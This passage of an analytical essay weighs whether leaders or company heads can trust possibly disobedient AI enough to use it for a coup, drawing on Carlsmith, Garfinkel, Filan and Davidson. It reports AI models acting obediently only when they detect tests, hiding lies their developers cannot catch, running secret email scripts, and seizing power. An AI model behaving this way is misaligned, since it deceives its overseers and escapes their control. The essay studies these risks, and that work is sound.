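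He compares them to genetically engineered chimpanzees that are cleverer than humans. In the laboratory, the chimpanzees design vaccines and military strategies in return for food and entertainment. They don't care about helping people, and would take power if that got them more food. But when a pandemic breaks out, it will be very hard to leave them in their cages. Like Bashir's militia, the chimpanzees are useful, which is a reason to rely on them but no evidence of what they would do with power.

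Decision-makers' incentives also matter. Carlsmith writes that some might use an AI they suspect is disobedient because they want profit or power, or because they fear that a rival will act first. They would be knowingly taking a gamble, as Halder may have been with the Ardennes plan, rather than misjudging the AI.

Carlsmith also expects the danger to grow as more organisations become able to build such systems, since even if most are careful, some will not be. The boldest are the ones who go ahead, and this would also be true among leaders planning a coup.

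His analysis concerns ordinary use and applies less well to a secret seizure of power. Lawsuits and angry customers do little to restrain someone who expects to be above the law. Being wrong about the AI is still personally dangerous, and probably more so. A leader planning a coup also has fewer excuses for ignorance, because he has to trust the AI with his life and so has every reason to test it well.

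Carlsmith accepts that competition doesn't always make people reckless. Drug companies race to be first, but regulation and legal liability keep most of them from sacrificing much safety. Ben Garfinkel raised a stronger objection in 2020. He argued that if AI improves gradually, people should notice disobedience well before it becomes catastrophic, and presumably won't continue with systems that keep failing in alarming ways.

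Carlsmith calls such early failures warning shots and agrees that they are valuable, but he gives several reasons not to depend on them. People may recognise a problem without being able to solve it. Punishing a model for lying may teach it to avoid only the lies that its developer can catch. Some developers will carry on despite the warnings. More capable models can also better predict which misbehaviour people will detect, so warnings may become rarer even if the models are no more obedient.

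The events of 2026 partly support both men. As Garfinkel expected, models misbehaved while people could still stop them, and OpenAI and Anthropic paused some of their work. The heads of those companies now have much more reason to doubt their models than they did in 2025. But in November, after its pauses, OpenAI had to disclose an agent's secret email scripts, which illustrates Carlsmith's point that people can recognise a problem without solving it. If the next year passes without a serious incident, the people who control AI could reasonably become more confident, but they would have to consider whether the models had become more obedient or only more careful.

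### Doubting an obedient system

Controllers can also make the opposite mistake and withhold an order because they wrongly doubt that the AI would obey it. This is an error of judgment even if the order was to seize power and everyone else is better off without it.

Tests can lead a controller to distrust an AI that would obey him. Suppose an obedient AI fails a simulation 10% of the time, perhaps because it misunderstands the order or, like Anthropic's newer models, misbehaves when it detects that the situation isn't real. Suppose a disobedient AI also fails only 10% of the time, because it usually detects the test and behaves. A failure is then equally likely from either kind, so a controller who was 80% sure of the system's obedience should still be 80% sure after it fails. If he rejects every system that fails, four out of five of them would have obeyed him.

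People also sometimes reject good advice from machines, as West Point cadets did when identifying aircraft. A leader who has read about the Hugging Face break-in may give it too much weight when judging a different model in a different setting.

Justified doubt and mistaken doubt can both stop a coup, because a leader may need to be extremely sure of his AI before acting. On AXRP, Filan imagines the head of a company who is 95% sure that his AI has no hidden aims. Filan says that such people seem to live well already, and that a one-in-twenty chance of helping a hostile AI to power is a bad bet for them. We can use the rule for coup plotters to work out how sure he needs to be, assuming that the plan will succeed if the AI obeys. If he would lose 19 times as much by being wrong as he would gain by being right, he needs to be more than 95% sure. If he would lose 100 times as much, he needs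 to be more than 99% sure, and he would still be just short of that after the AI passed the good test once.

AI Futures Project similarly argues that a chief executive may have to be "unreasonably confident" to go ahead, because an AI that serves him and one that is exploiting him look the same from outside. The group hopes that this will deter people. But if only an unreasonably confident leader would act, those who do act will tend to be the ones who have misjudged their AI.

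Davidson was at first unconvinced by Filan's argument. He said that a company that releases a model has already accepted some risk that it has hidden aims, perhaps 5% or 0.5%, and that training it to be loyal to one man would not obviously increase that risk. Filan answered that a coup would also require the chief to spread his AI through the army faster than he otherwise would, or rival systems might block him. Davidson called this a good point and agreed that a company worried about its AI's aims would hesitate to spread it that quickly.

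He still expects many companies to put their AI everywhere because they won't be very worried. The pauses of 2026 suggest that some companies are more worried than he expects, although they kept releasing new models in the same months.

Doubt about whether an AI will obey restrains a leader less when he is gambling for resurrection. He needs far less than an 81.6% chance of obedience, so better tests would probably not change his decision. But the decision of a company chief with a comfortable life does depend on how well he judges the AI.
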